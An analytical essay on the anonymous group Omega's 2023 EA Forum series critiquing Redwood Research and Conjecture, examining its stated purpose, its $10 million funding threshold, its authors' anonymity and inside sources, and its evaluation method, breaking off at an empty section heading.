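# Omega's 2023 series "Critiques of prominent AI safety labs": its aims, authors and method

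## What the series was and why it was written

In 2023 a small anonymous group writing as "Omega" published *Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs*, a series of long evaluations of AI safety research organizations. Omega finished two, on the nonprofit Redwood Research and the startup Conjecture, and then wrote an introduction to the series. Both organizations worked on technical AI safety (TAIS), research on making AI systems behave as intended, as distinct from policy work. The posts appeared on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, and on LessWrong, which has many of the same readers.

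### The setting

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members came to see advanced AI as a grave danger, and by 2023 the movement was supplying much of the money and many of the recruits for technical AI safety. The largest single source of that money was the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It says its support for AI safety began in 2015, and most of its funds have come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

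Redwood shows how closely AI safety labs, their funders and the EA movement were connected. It started in 2021, got most of its funding from Open Philanthropy and, by Omega's account, hired almost exclusively from the EA movement. It ran a bootcamp that taught machine learning (ML) engineering to newcomers. It also ran Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley of about 30,000 square feet, where staff from Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and several safety and EA groups had desks.

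Until late 2022 the movement had a second big funder, the FTX Future Fund, a charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. People in the movement spoke of a "funding overhang", meaning more money than good projects to spend it on. FTX collapsed that November, and so did the fund. Both labs that Omega later critiqued had ties to FTX. The Future Fund had awarded Redwood $6.6 million that never arrived, and FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was among Conjecture's investors.

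The collapse of FTX made governance a worry for people who had trusted prominent figures in the movement without much checking. In the introduction, Omega cites the crisis to show how much an organization's governance can matter. Some readers shared this concern even though they disliked the critiques. One replied to Omega in *Omega's Shortform*, a thread of short informal posts on the EA Forum. This reader disagreed strongly with both critiques but wanted more people to probe organizations in the field after FTX, including the character of their leaders.

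### The three texts

The evaluation of Redwood came out on 31 March 2023. Omega judged that Redwood had produced some useful research, but much less than its funding and prominence would suggest. They blamed a shortage of senior machine learning researchers and too little contact with the wider ML research community, and they described serious problems in the work culture at Redwood and Constellation. They also said they were "cautiously optimistic" about Redwood's future, since many successful organizations had changed course at a similar size.

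The evaluation of Conjecture followed on 12 June 2023 and was much harsher. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour had founded Conjecture in London in late 2021 as a venture-funded, for-profit company. Omega considered its research low in quality, thought it had grown too fast, saw no clear plan for reconciling profit with safety, and had concerns about the character and trustworthiness of Leahy, the chief executive. Omega advised most people to work elsewhere and funders to withhold funding until Conjecture addressed these concerns. Conjecture's leadership, who had seen a draft, called the evaluation a "hit piece" and declined to answer it line by line.

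In the introduction, dated 18 July 2023, Omega sets out the purpose of the series, the rule for choosing subjects and the method, and says that they had revised their process since the first post. They evaluate no new organization, but they repeat their low opinion of Conjecture's research and defend it against commenters who had called it unfair.

### A purpose stated late

Omega did not explain in the Redwood post why there should be a series, but it hoped the post itself would help bring about change at Redwood and inform the community around it, "including potential employees, collaborators and funders". Most of its advice was for Redwood's leadership: to recruit and keep senior researchers, write up more work in a form outsiders can use, and standardize the length of work trials. It made a more pointed suggestion to funders, that some of the early money might have done more good in existing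 labs and in a wider variety of new ones.

In a comment on the Conjecture post, a reader using the name JWS found it strange that the two evaluations and Omega's short posts gave no reason for the project, and suggested that a "Post 0" should have come first. Omega agreed and gave a reason, which the introduction later repeated almost word for word. Many people were trying to get into technical AI safety. Without inside knowledge, they would apply to the best-known organizations, and an organization becomes well known through its funding, press coverage and volume of output as well as the quality of its research. Criticism of those organizations circulated in private conversations that junior people seldom heard. Omega wanted to make it public so that newcomers could choose better.

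An anecdote in a footnote to the Redwood post illustrates the problem Omega had in mind, in which a newcomer hears a confident recommendation and has no means of checking it. According to Omega, a speaker at a machine learning camp in Berkeley in the winter of 2022–23 told participants that only one person had a good research agenda. That person was Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center and, Omega noted, a member of Redwood's board. The speaker said Christiano sent all his ideas to Redwood, so a job there was the best thing to aim for. Omega was reminded of the years around 2015 to 2017, when people recommended the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older AI safety organization, largely because they trusted its staff. The camp anecdote is a single unsourced story.

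Omega probably did not invent this purpose entirely to satisfy a critic, since the Conjecture post had already given career advice at length before JWS asked anything. In that post, Omega argued that a connection to EA attracts members of the movement to an employer even when they could achieve more in another job. But the emphasis had shifted. In March the intended readers were Redwood itself and the people who might fund, join or work with it, and by July they were mainly job-seekers. In a reflection after the Conjecture post, Omega admitted that explaining the series was one of the "super basic things" they had failed to do.

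The same discussion changed what Omega called their work. Another commenter asked why they were writing critiques instead of evaluations, since critiques seemed to look only for faults. Omega answered that they meant to weigh both good and bad, and that the word "critique" may have misled people. They then defended a tilt toward the negative, arguing that organizations already advertise their strengths to recruits and funders, while few people gain anything by pointing out weaknesses. A third reader objected that an evaluator should give faults the weight they deserve, not lean one way to compensate for everyone else. Omega replied that they were not trying to strike any particular balance, which is hard to reconcile with their defense of a negative tilt. The introduction opens by describing the posts as "a series of evaluations", but it still calls them critiques in several places, and the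 title did not change.

Omega later replaced the opening paragraphs of both evaluations on the EA Forum with a pointer to the introduction, but the LessWrong copies keep the original openings. New readers on the EA Forum therefore see the July rationale before the March text. Omega acknowledged that the LessWrong copy of the Redwood post went up "several weeks late". Until then, LessWrong had only a linkpost, *Critiques of Redwood Research*, which summarized the main criticisms. The EA Forum page that gathers the series still states the funding threshold but not the purpose of the series.

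### Redwood's ties to its funder

The Redwood post also raised concerns about conflicts of interest with Open Philanthropy. Omega reported that two members of Redwood's leadership were or had been in relationships with an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, that a Redwood board member was married to a different grantmaker there, and that one of Open Philanthropy's co-chief executives sat on Redwood's board. Open Philanthropy also paid Redwood for the use of Constellation, where many Open Philanthropy staff worked. Omega suggested that poorly controlled conflicts of interest "might be partly responsible" for so much money going to so young an organization, and feared that these ties could keep Open Philanthropy from judging Redwood impartially.

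They linked this to Redwood's habit of leaving much of its research unpublished. Labs normally have to publish partly because funders who do not know their staff need something to judge. Omega said Open Philanthropy could learn of Redwood's plans and thinking through the board, the staff and the shared office. Redwood therefore had less reason to write up its work for outsiders, who were left with less evidence to check the funder's judgement.

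The argument is plausible, but Omega did not show that any conflict had altered a grant. Omega did not date the relationships in the post or say whether the grantmakers concerned took part in the decisions, and one commenter asked for both facts. Another thought it was normal and even responsible for a funder to take a board seat, and pointed out that investors in FTX had been criticized for not taking one. Omega left a fuller discussion for a later post on Constellation and Open Philanthropy.

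Readers also disagreed about where the money would have gone without Redwood. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, doubted that Open Philanthropy would have given much more to other labs, because grantmakers were limited more by time than by money. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, replied that Redwood had also taken up grantmakers' time, probably more than most grantees had, given the link through the board. He was disappointed that Open Philanthropy had passed over some academics he considered obvious choices. A grantmaker there explained that they had spent November and December working full-time on applications from people who had lost funding in the FTX crash, and could not pursue Steinhardt's suggestions. This partly supports Nanda's view, at least for that winter.

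### The ten-million-dollar rule

From the first post, Omega said they would look at AI safety organizations that had received more than $10 million a year. In the introduction they added that the organizations should also have had "limited external evaluation".

Omega also gave two reasons for the threshold. First, large organizations are the most visible and have the most influence on the rest of the field, so misperceptions of them do more harm. Second, a large organization can answer its critics with a small part of its resources. In a comment, Omega added that they would not scrutinize an individual or a small organization this closely.

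The argument from influence is strong for Redwood, which trained newcomers and ran an office that much of the field used. The argument that the labs had the capacity to respond is weaker. Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, replied at some length in the comments, but Conjecture, which had more than twenty staff, refused to give a detailed answer. This was partly because the draft referred to private conversations without enough detail for a substantive response, a problem that extra staff time would not have solved.

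Omega excluded MIRI and OpenAI, saying that others had already discussed and criticized both. They linked to three earlier pieces on OpenAI, but their support for the claim about MIRI was weaker. A reader complained that none of the links in the Redwood post seemed to criticize MIRI, and Omega explained that one led to Christiano's critique of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Disagreeing with a founder's views is quite different from evaluating an organization's staff, output and governance, as Omega did for Redwood and Conjecture.

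Redwood fits the condition about outside evaluation better. The public assessments Omega collected were endorsements from around the time of Redwood's launch, by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy and Nate Soares of MIRI. Two of the three had a direct connection to Redwood, Christiano through its board and Cotra through its main funder.

### The rule against the figures

By Omega's own numbers, Redwood and Conjecture were both close to the threshold. Omega counted just over $21 million in funding for Redwood since its start, with $20 million from Open Philanthropy and $1.27 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. About two-thirds, or $14 million, was for Redwood's own work, and the remaining $7 million or so paid for Constellation. Conjecture had raised roughly $10 million in 2022, and Omega knew of no later round. Dividing funding by each organization's age when Omega wrote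 gives the following rough rates.

| Money counted | Total | Period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood, with Constellation | $21 million | about 2 years | about $10.5 million |
| Redwood, own work only | $14 million | about 2 years | about $7 million |
| Conjecture, 2022 alone | $10 million | 1 year | about $10 million |
| Conjecture, since founding | $10 million | about 1.5 years | about $7 million |

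Redwood passes only if the money for its office, Constellation, is counted. After Thomas objected in the comments to the use of $20 million, Omega edited the post and told readers to use $14 million, which leaves out the office, when considering research. They did not do this consistently. The post put Redwood's funding at 3.5 times that of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an academic group at Berkeley with about $3 million a year. That ratio matches Redwood's funding with Constellation included, $10.5 million a year. Without Constellation, Redwood's funding would be $7 million a year and the ratio about 2.3.

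The funder's records further weaken the case for Redwood. Open Philanthropy lists four grants totalling $9.42 million for 2021, followed by a grant of $10.7 million "over 18 months". Together these match Omega's $20 million. But Omega described the second grant as one year's budget, when over eighteen months it comes to about $7.1 million a year, office included. Open Philanthropy later added $5.3 million, which is not in Omega's total. Even if Redwood had spent all of that within the same eighteen months, its spending would have been only about $10.7 million a year.

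Conjecture meets the threshold only if a single round of investment counts as annual income. Startups usually raise money to last more than a year, and "roughly $10 million" is not clearly "more than $10 million" anyway. When a commenter brought up the two organizations' output, Omega called their budgets and team sizes comparable. That is fair if Constellation is excluded, but then both organizations fall below the threshold.

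Omega may have meant a total and written "per year" loosely. Elsewhere in the introduction, they describe the organizations they cover as having more than $10 million "in funding", without giving a period. If the threshold is a total, Redwood qualifies easily and Conjecture just about does. CHAI also qualifies, since by Omega's figures it had $11 million over five years from Open Philanthropy alone, but Omega used it only as a comparison for Redwood. Anthropic, the AI company Omega planned to cover next, would have met the threshold on either reading. For the two organizations Omega did evaluate, the threshold works better as a rough description of "large and prominent" than as the test that selected them.

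## The authors, their inside knowledge and their anonymity

Omega told readers little about themselves, and what they did say changed. In the March post on Redwood, they described the authors as two technical AI safety researchers, one senior (more than four years of experience) and one junior, plus others who had spent significant time in the Bay Area community. In the July introduction, they listed the primary authors as one technical researcher with more than four years of experience and one non-technical person with experience in the EA community. They added that others had contributed to some of the posts.

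Both descriptions can be true. In March Omega was listing everyone behind a single post, and the non-technical author may have been one of the "others". In July they were describing the series' main authors. But a reader in March would have pictured two researchers with some helpers, which was misleading about who did the writing. Shortly after the Redwood post came out, Omega published reflections by its "main contributor", who had no background in technical AI safety. Omega wrote as the "non-technical primary author" again after the second evaluation, in *Brief reflections on the Conjecture post and it's reception*.

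The main writer recommended this arrangement to others, arguing that experts often have good criticisms but lack the time or energy to write them up, so a non-expert who can write should sit down with them and help. The writer also pushed back on points that would not be obvious to a non-technical reader, and believed this made some of the technical criticisms more specific.

Several people contributed to the Redwood post, and the same writer admitted not having examined some of their contributions closely enough before publishing, partly to avoid waiting for replies. Omega had to correct a passage about the atmosphere at Constellation within hours. It went back to the person who had supplied the passage and removed an incident that had happened somewhere else.

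### What "we" meant

Omega wrote almost everything in the first person plural, which hides differences between the authors, but some of these show in the comments. When a reader challenged a comparison between Redwood's funding and OpenAI's, Omega replied that whoever wrote that comment had not known OpenAI was once a nonprofit. In another reply, "written in first person because one post author wrote it", its author discussed academic publishing from experience and estimated that the wasteful parts of peer review took no more than 5% of a project's time. And when Jacob Steinhardt defended the research ability of Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief technology officer, Omega answered that "some of the contributors" had changed their view of him.

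Some readers gave the posts weight because of who they thought the authors were. A commenter named Marius pointed out that Omega had presented themselves, early in the Conjecture post, as experienced in alignment. He expected people to put a lot of weight on the post as a result, and felt Omega was not using that power responsibly. A less experienced job-seeker, he said, might read it and not apply. Omega stood by their advice but told readers to make up their own minds rather than defer, "especially to an anonymous group of individuals!"

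It is also unclear how senior Omega's technical author was. When Omega criticised Redwood for its shortage of senior machine learning researchers, they noted that the most experienced one had spent four years at OpenAI, and compared this to the experience of someone straight out of a PhD. Yet they called their own technical author senior based on "more than four years" of experience. The two standards don't quite contradict each other, because the phrase could cover a much longer career, and four years was a fairly long time in a field as young as AI safety. Omega also counted safety and machine learning experience separately, crediting Shlegeris with up to seven years in safety while faulting his machine learning experience. But they never said how much machine learning research their own senior author had done, although that was the experience they found lacking at Redwood.

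Readers who took the series for the joint work of senior researchers therefore have reason to trust its claims less, though not all to the same degree. Its judgements about the quality of technical research may rest largely on one experienced person, supported by occasional contributors and outside reviewers. There is much less reason to discount its judgements about management, governance and working conditions, because a non-technical person who knows the community may be as good a witness on these as a researcher, or a better one.

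### What the inside position supplied

For the Redwood post, the authors talked to current and former staff, the leadership, and people who spent time at Constellation. They could therefore report things that readers could not have learned from Redwood's papers. They said that at least four people had left, considered leaving or turned down work there because of the culture and the lack of diversity, mainly of gender. They had heard of a work trial that lasted four months. They also reported that ten or more people, including five Constellation members, felt pressure to conform or defer to others at Constellation.

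They also had some knowledge of Redwood's unpublished research, though possibly only second-hand. Omega wrote that some of their reviewers had seen this work and that "from our observations" it was generally weaker than what Redwood had published. Elsewhere in the post they called themselves external evaluators and said that the unpublished work was hard for an outsider to assess objectively. They did not say how much of it anyone had seen, or whether either main author had read any.

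One commenter gave the account of Redwood's culture some support, saying they had worked there, had an awful experience and had not known that others had similar stories. A woman from ARC Evals, a group that had used the Constellation office, said she felt very comfortable there and had never felt she needed to defer, though she acknowledged that others might feel differently. Neither comment shows how common the problems were. A moderator also posted a notice, which the EA Forum was starting to add to anonymous content, advising readers to wait for corroboration before changing their minds much. The moderators did not want to remove such content because they thought it was important to air these issues.

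### What it prevented

In the introduction, Omega said they would cite sources who agreed to be cited. They often could not say when a claim came from their own inside knowledge, because this might reveal who they were.

The claims the authors had the best evidence for could look like the ones with the least evidence. If one of the authors had watched something happen, the reader might find only a bare statement or an "our impression is", which could equally introduce a guess. Readers also couldn't tell how many separate people a claim came from, or whether the authors were among them.

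Omega also left out details to protect other people. The post said that Redwood had "terminated" some of its more experienced machine learning staff, and a commenter asked whether they had been fired or had quit, and whether they were among the departures mentioned elsewhere in the post. Omega answered that, to their knowledge, Redwood had let them go, and that the people who quit were different ones who left later. An earlier draft had named a few of them, but Omega cut the names "due to anonymity concerns". This was considerate, but it made the post harder to follow and check.

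In the most serious example, Omega alleged that Conjecture had pitched venture capitalists on a more product-focused vision than it presented to people in EA. Marius had asked current and former Conjecture employees, and his impression was that Leahy had been very direct with investors about wanting to reduce existential risk. Omega replied that their sources had spoken either to investors or to Conjecture leaders who took part in the negotiations. They asked how close Marius's sources had been to those negotiations, and he said he could not share that.

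At that point neither side could go any further. Another commenter, who had been thinking of writing a critical post about Conjecture, put the same concern first in a list of three. This is some evidence that the allegation did not begin with Omega, but it is weaker than it looks, because in a small community two people may have heard the same story from the same person. Omega told Marius that it was reasonable to discount the claim, given how little they could disclose.

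### Why they hid, and what it cost them

Omega said in both the Redwood post and the introduction that they would have preferred to publish under their own names but believed it would be professionally unwise. They put this more strongly in a comment in the Conjecture part of *Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs*, saying they were giving up any credit for the work "in order to protect against retaliation". They did not say who might retaliate or how.

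The fear was plausible, because many potential employers and grantmakers worked from the office that Omega was criticizing. But a stated fear of retaliation is not good evidence of how much retaliation there is. In *the number of burner accounts is too damn high*, an EA Forum discussion about throwaway accounts, a commenter argued that people overstate the danger. The commenter reasoned that readers sympathize with someone who hides from professional retaliation and think less of someone who hides from being "looked at funny", so people with either motive will claim the first. The commenter still thought EA institutions punished dissent about as much as other white-collar employers do, and mainly doubted that Forum posts led to much of that punishment. This general argument cannot show what Omega's motives were.

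Omega also warned readers not to assume that the authors were unbiased or had nothing to gain, "personally or professionally", from the critiques. In March they added that they had done their best to remain impartial, but they left that out in July. The warning is honest but not very usable, because readers who don't know, for example, whether an author once worked for a rival lab can't tell which passages to discount. Its vagueness is also inconsistent with Omega's treatment of Redwood, whose ties to Open Philanthropy they had listed in detail. In the Conjecture post they recommended other employers by name, without saying whether they had ties to any of them.

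The main writer thought anonymity had made the Redwood post better. Omega reported feeling "less ego" and less attachment to the criticisms, which made it easier to look for the truth than to protect a reputation. But the writer was proud of the work and sad that nobody would recognize the effort. It is hard to know how far to trust the claim that anonymity helped. Worry about reputation can make an author defensive, but it also makes an author check things, and the main writer had just conceded that some contributions got too little scrutiny. On the other hand, Omega kept one name throughout, answered critics under it and corrected mistakes, so the group still had the pseudonym's reputation to protect, even if the members' own reputations were not at risk.

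The main writer took the criticism of the Conjecture post hard and was upset that some commenters seemed to suspect deception. Omega wrote that "sometimes it feels like people don't realize that we are people too" and added that people might have phrased their comments differently had the authors not been anonymous. Anonymity may have played a part, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the Redwood post was just as anonymous and the same writer had reported that everyone involved was "really happy" with the response to it. The Conjecture post was much more negative, with stronger recommendations and a long section on one man's character.

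### Can a hidden author vouch for anything?

The most careful objection came from the commenter JWS, who had also asked why the series existed. JWS accepted that anonymity is sometimes necessary and believed that Omega was acting in good faith, citing their practice of showing drafts to the labs. The objection concerned claims that nobody else could check, such as Omega's report that Conjecture's outreach was reducing goodwill among British policymakers. Because the writers, their sources and the policymakers were all unnamed, JWS had almost no way to judge whether this was true. If the post had been signed, readers could have relied on whatever trust the authors had earned through their work in AI safety. Without names they could not, and the dispute became "he said / she said".

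JWS also said that the professional consequences Omega feared would not be wholly unjustified if they came from publishing prominent and very negative assessments that turned out to be wrong. JWS took no position on whether Omega's assessments were wrong.

Omega replied that they too were frustrated at being unable to share more. They found their sources credible and did not think an issue should stay hidden just because readers would have to decide whom to trust. They said anyone deciding whether to work with Conjecture should talk to people they trusted and draw their own conclusions, and then added similar advice to the post.

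This is sensible advice for someone with contacts in the field. But the newcomers Omega most wanted to help lack such contacts, so the advice largely leaves them with the original problem. Omega's answer justifies publishing the allegation as a lead to follow up, but not treating it as established.

JWS's objection also does not apply to much of the series. Omega criticized Leahy for claiming in 2019 to have replicated GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They compared the score he had published for his model on a standard test of text prediction, 43.79, with OpenAI's 18.34, where lower is better. Anyone can look up both numbers, so it does not matter who compared them. A qualified reader can likewise check the criticisms of published research against the research itself. Anonymity weakens the series most where Omega reported private conduct, and in the Conjecture post those reports supported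 some of the most serious conclusions.

### The August 2022 channel

Conjecture's leadership questioned whether the authors should have had some of their information. In its reply to the draft, Conjecture said that most of the content came from private discussions and documents it had shared in August 2022 with the FTX Future Fund team and about 15 "regrantors", people to whom the fund had given money to distribute. Omega had not disclosed this. According to Conjecture, either someone had leaked the material to the authors or one of the authors had been involved in the regranting, and either would breach confidentiality. Conjecture also said that much of the information was out of date and that Omega had used it selectively. It offered to publish the whole Slack discussion if the other participants agreed.

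Omega denied the main claim. They wrote that more than 90% of the post rested on public information and on their own views, formed through conversations with Conjecture and others in the field. They identified three passages that Conjecture might have had in mind. They removed the first, which described a conversation about the company's original research priorities, and cut the figures for its growth plans from the second. They kept the third, a section alleging that Conjecture and Leahy misrepresented themselves, and said it did not come from the 2022 discussions.

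Omega has the better case on the question of "most", at least for the version they published. Much of that post discusses Conjecture's research posts, its published policy on keeping dangerous findings secret, and Leahy's public record. But the 90% figure combines public documents with impressions from private conversations, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the post they could check. The published version also includes unsourced statements about Conjecture's finances, including that a funding round aimed at EA investors had largely failed. Omega could have learned these from many people.

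Omega also did not say whether they had seen material from the channel, or how they had learned the two details they removed. A full answer might have exposed an author or a source, so their silence is not an admission. Conjecture did not publicly match passages in the draft with messages in the channel. The removals suggest that Omega took the concern seriously, but they do not prove a breach.

Even some sympathetic readers remained uneasy about privacy. One replied to Omega that they had upvoted the Conjecture post because they thought such critiques were healthy, but felt it revealed too much, though they couldn't quite say why. They doubted that ordinary Forum users were in a position to judge the personal matters in it.

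### The proposal for a panel

A separate post on the EA Forum attacked anonymous "hit pieces", and Omega's in particular. Its author appealed to the right to face one's accuser and wanted Omega to disclose immediately all of its writers' funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest. The author also wanted the community to agree on principles for anonymous criticism. The post accepted that anonymity has its uses, especially for whistleblowers, but called anonymous advice to stop hiring at an organization or stop funding it obviously open to abuse. As a compromise, it suggested that a small panel of trusted people from different organizations could review anonymous critics' credentials, funding and biases.

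The post was unpopular, with a score of −25, and its author used a throwaway account. A commenter argued that if someone felt the need to hide just to criticize a pseudonymous account with a few posts, people feared the consequences of criticism more than the commenter had expected. This seemed to support Omega's choice to stay anonymous. The inference is suggestive, but it rests on one person who did not explain their motives. The post's author saw no inconsistency and offered to go through verification too, if a procedure existed. They had also declared that they had no connection to Redwood, Conjecture or Anthropic. Readers had to take that on trust, which illustrated the case for a panel.

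A panel could have used employment records and a few references to confirm the authors' experience, their employers and funders, and whether any of them had worked for, applied to or quarrelled with a lab they evaluated. It could then have published a short statement without names. It could also have checked the authors' names, with Conjecture's help, against the list of people in the August 2022 channel. That would have shown whether an author had taken part, though not whether a participant had leaked material to an author.

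The proposed check on the authors could have done much less to settle the allegations themselves, because the disputed claims depended mostly on the authors' sources. A panel with a wider remit could have interviewed those sources in confidence, confirmed that they held the positions Omega attributed to them and counted how many separate people supported each claim. Even then, the panel would often have had only one person's memory of a conversation. Checking credentials also could not have shown whether Conjecture's research was good.

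The practical obstacle was finding panel members whom both the labs and the authors would trust. The field is so small that many obvious candidates would have had ties to the labs or their funders. Still, Omega did not keep their identities absolutely secret, since they wanted another technical contributor whom they could trust enough to tell who they were. Even without a panel, they could have disclosed whether any author had worked for, or competed for funding with, the lab under review. Answering no would have revealed little about who they were, though answering yes might have considerably narrowed the list of possible authors.

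## How the authors judged an organization

Omega described their full method only in the introduction, which they published after both evaluations. They judged organizations on five criteria: research output, research agenda, team, strategy and governance, and culture. They gave the most weight to research output, meaning how much good research the organization had published. To assess the team, they asked how many researchers were senior, how experienced the leaders were, and whether those leaders were trustworthy or had conflicts of interest. They did not score organizations or say how much weight they gave each of the other four criteria.

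The two evaluations follow this scheme loosely. The Redwood post discusses culture at length, but the Conjecture post has no section on what it was like to work there. One commenter reported hearing at least half a dozen stories from people who had worked at Conjecture or considered working there, none of them positive. A current employee replied that they enjoyed the job and that all six colleagues they had asked did too. Neither sample is strong evidence, since people who stay in a job tend to like it more than people who leave.

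The criteria also don't clearly cover public advocacy, which was a large part of Conjecture's work. One commenter thought the company deserved credit for speaking publicly about stopping frontier AI development. Omega welcomed greater public awareness of the risks but feared that Conjecture's outreach was alarmist.

Omega judged seniority partly by credentials, which drew objections. When Omega told one commenter that many research scientist jobs at labs such as DeepMind asked for a PhD, Nanda replied that a lot of these requirements were "gatekeeping nonsense". He would rate someone with four years at a top AI lab notably above a new PhD graduate, whereas the Redwood post had treated the two as comparable. Steinhardt defended Shlegeris by assessing his ability directly, which changed some contributors' minds. He thought Shlegeris was weaker at empirical machine learning than most people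 with PhDs in the field but very strong conceptually, and overall on par with a research scientist at a top university. The post still says that Shlegeris has "a limited ML research background", and the revised view appears only in the comments.

### The academic benchmark

Omega measured an organization's output against the best existing safety research and academia. They did not think academic safety research was always novel or insightful, but valued its standards of rigor.

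For Redwood, Omega compared what it considered the lab's best paper, *Interpretability in the Wild*, with two papers from elsewhere. *Interpretability in the Wild* traces how a small language model performs one simple task. According to Omega, two independent researchers had done most of the work on one of the outside papers, and two PhD students had written the other. Omega found Redwood's paper no more impressive than these, although Redwood had far more money.

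Omega admitted to cherry-picking the outside papers but argued that this was fair because they had picked Redwood's best work too. But Redwood is one lab, and the other two papers came from a whole field whose failures Omega left out. Nanda, who had done the core research for one of them, was flattered but called the argument "poor and somewhat unfair". Another commenter, Nuno Sempere, pointed out that a few good papers produced cheaply elsewhere do not show that Redwood's work should have cost less. Omega agreed that they needed to spell out a step in the argument. They then estimated that Redwood could have produced at least as much for $4–8 million over two years, and that it had spent 25–30% of its money expanding projects before it had a research agenda it was confident in. They did not show how they reached either estimate.

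A footnote to the Redwood post contains a better comparison, because it includes the weaker papers as well. By Omega's count, Sergey Levine's lab at Berkeley produced 30 papers in 2022 on a substantially smaller budget than Redwood's, and five of them were as good as Redwood's. However, the lab also had 22 graduate students and 29 part-time undergraduates, and Omega acknowledged that the lab's papers were less relevant to alignment.

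The published critique of Conjecture uses a workshop paper as its standard, a format for early work that requires less novelty than a full conference paper. Omega thought all of Conjecture's research combined would fall short of it. This was probably not the original standard. Marius objected to Omega's holding Conjecture's posts to the standard of a conference publication, and another commenter put the benchmark "average ML conference paper" in quotation marks. Omega edited the paragraph on 14 June, two days after publication, and logged the change as a clarification. If the edit lowered the standard, Omega should have said so in the log, because falling short of a workshop paper is a much harsher finding than falling short of a conference paper.

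### From draft to edit log

Omega drew on published research, news articles and interviews, as well as private conversations and their own observations. They then sent the organization a draft. Redwood supplied corrections and objected to the statement that its leaders did not see culture as a priority. Omega kept the statement and noted Redwood's disagreement beside it. Conjecture's full reply appears at the end of the post about it, followed by Omega's account of which changes they made and which they declined.

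The first evaluation, of Redwood, had less outside review than the second. The post mentions "our reviewers", so Omega had evidently consulted some other people, but they said that with more time they would have shown the final version to a few readers outside Redwood. They thought such readers would have caught some of the commenters' objections, including Sempere's. For later posts they promised five to ten expert reviewers, including people likely to disagree, and a section stating their conclusions outright. They had hesitated to include such a section in the Redwood post for fear of seeming too negative.

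Omega made both changes in the Conjecture post, but neither worked quite as intended. The reviewers were experienced alignment researchers who shared much of the authors' background knowledge, so they did not have trouble where ordinary readers later did. In a later reflection, Omega planned to recruit "typical" readers for the next round. The new section of conclusions was meant to make the post clearer, but Omega thought it was also what readers had found so strong.

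Omega sometimes cited reviewers' lack of objection as support for a claim. When a LessWrong reader asked what they meant by saying that Conjecture lacked stature in the field, Omega cited conversations with many senior researchers, including a handful who had reviewed the post and "didn't disagree with this point". A reviewer of such a long post may have passed over the sentence.

After publication, Omega answered comments and logged substantive edits. The Redwood log shows that at 10:39 on the morning of publication, Omega removed the misplaced Constellation incident, a claim about people feeling uncomfortable at being flirted with. Four days later Omega revised another passage on the same office, after a commenter called Larks complained that "social pressure to defer or act a certain way" could describe any workplace. Omega explained that people felt they had to fit in with what funders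 and senior leaders seemed to want, for example in conversations over lunch, and added some of this to the post.

The log shows that Omega corrected themselves quickly and in public. But the flirting claim was an allegation about a workplace, and one message to its source before publication would have kept them from publishing it.

### Ambitious research and early failure

The longest dispute was over hits-based research, which accepts many failures in the hope of a few large successes. It began with Redwood's adversarial training project, in which researchers searched for inputs that made a model fail and trained the model on them. Redwood had hoped to build a system that never continued a story by describing someone getting hurt, but in September 2022 its staff wrote that they had fallen well short.

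Omega called this failure "wholly unsurprising". Machine learning researchers had been trying to defend models against such attacks for almost a decade, but even the best image classifiers were still right less than half the time on a standard test when an attacker altered the pictures almost imperceptibly. Redwood had taken on a harder problem, in which the attacker could use any input at all. Omega thought a more thorough literature review and conversations with specialists could have saved considerable time and money.

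Steinhardt, who had advised Redwood on the later stages of this work, worried that Omega's method "would make any ambitious research program look bad, especially early on". After any ambitious project fails, he argued, someone can tell a convincing story about why it was bound to fail. People had advised him against many of his own most successful projects, and would have felt vindicated if those had failed. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem and blamed the execution. Redwood had pursued two difficult goals at once, one of them chosen somewhat arbitrarily, and had taken several months to abandon approaches that it should have given up after one or two.

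Omega replied that they had never meant to criticize the choice of problem, and edited the post to say so. They also conceded that more reading beforehand might lead researchers to dismiss good ideas too early, but they kept their complaint about background research. Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, rejected it, saying Redwood had reviewed the literature at the start, including the papers Omega linked to, and had discussed the proposal with relevant experts. Steinhardt recalled the team being stuck for a few weeks on a standard problem in the literature, and thought Redwood had since come to take related work more seriously. Omega therefore seems to have been partly right that unfamiliarity with the literature slowed the team, but wrong to suggest that Redwood had not reviewed it.

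Marius made a similar objection in Conjecture's defense. As he understood it, the company had been unhappy with the pace of its first big project and switched to sprints of about two weeks. It published preliminary results and moved on if they were not promising enough. He argued that labs like this find little until they find something big, so judging them on early results would push everyone toward small, safe projects and turn alignment into "academia 2.0".

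A commenter called Rohin asked how funders should then decide, since they should not have to fund everyone who claimed to be pursuing hits, and asked Marius to give any reasons to expect a hit from Conjecture. Marius replied that a grant is a bet on a team's ability to find good directions, and that Conjecture's response to its early results counted in its favor. He also defended the results, saying that some of Conjecture's interpretability work, done by about three people in two weeks, had led several independent researchers he knew to change direction.

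Omega welcomed this as useful evidence but said that the cost of Conjecture's misses had to be counted along with its hits. That is fair, though they had not done the same for the academic papers they compared with Redwood's. They also argued that process mattered less than people. Paul Christiano had produced important work before he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and Omega knew of nothing equally significant by Conjecture's leaders. Even if Conjecture copied all of ARC's process, Omega would expect more from ARC per person. The exchange improved the evaluation, because on 16 June Omega added a passage to the post on the Conjecture team's track record, a reason the first version had left unstated.

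In the introduction, Omega said that a lab without a major success should still investigate a question deeply enough to evaluate it at least broadly. A rigorous negative result would count, because it saves others from a dead end. This standard answers much of Steinhardt's worry. Redwood also fares better under it than in the March post, since it tested a definite goal, published a conference paper on the work and said openly that it had missed the target. The standard gives more support to Omega's complaint that Conjecture's hypotheses were too unclear to test.

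### The 33 person-years

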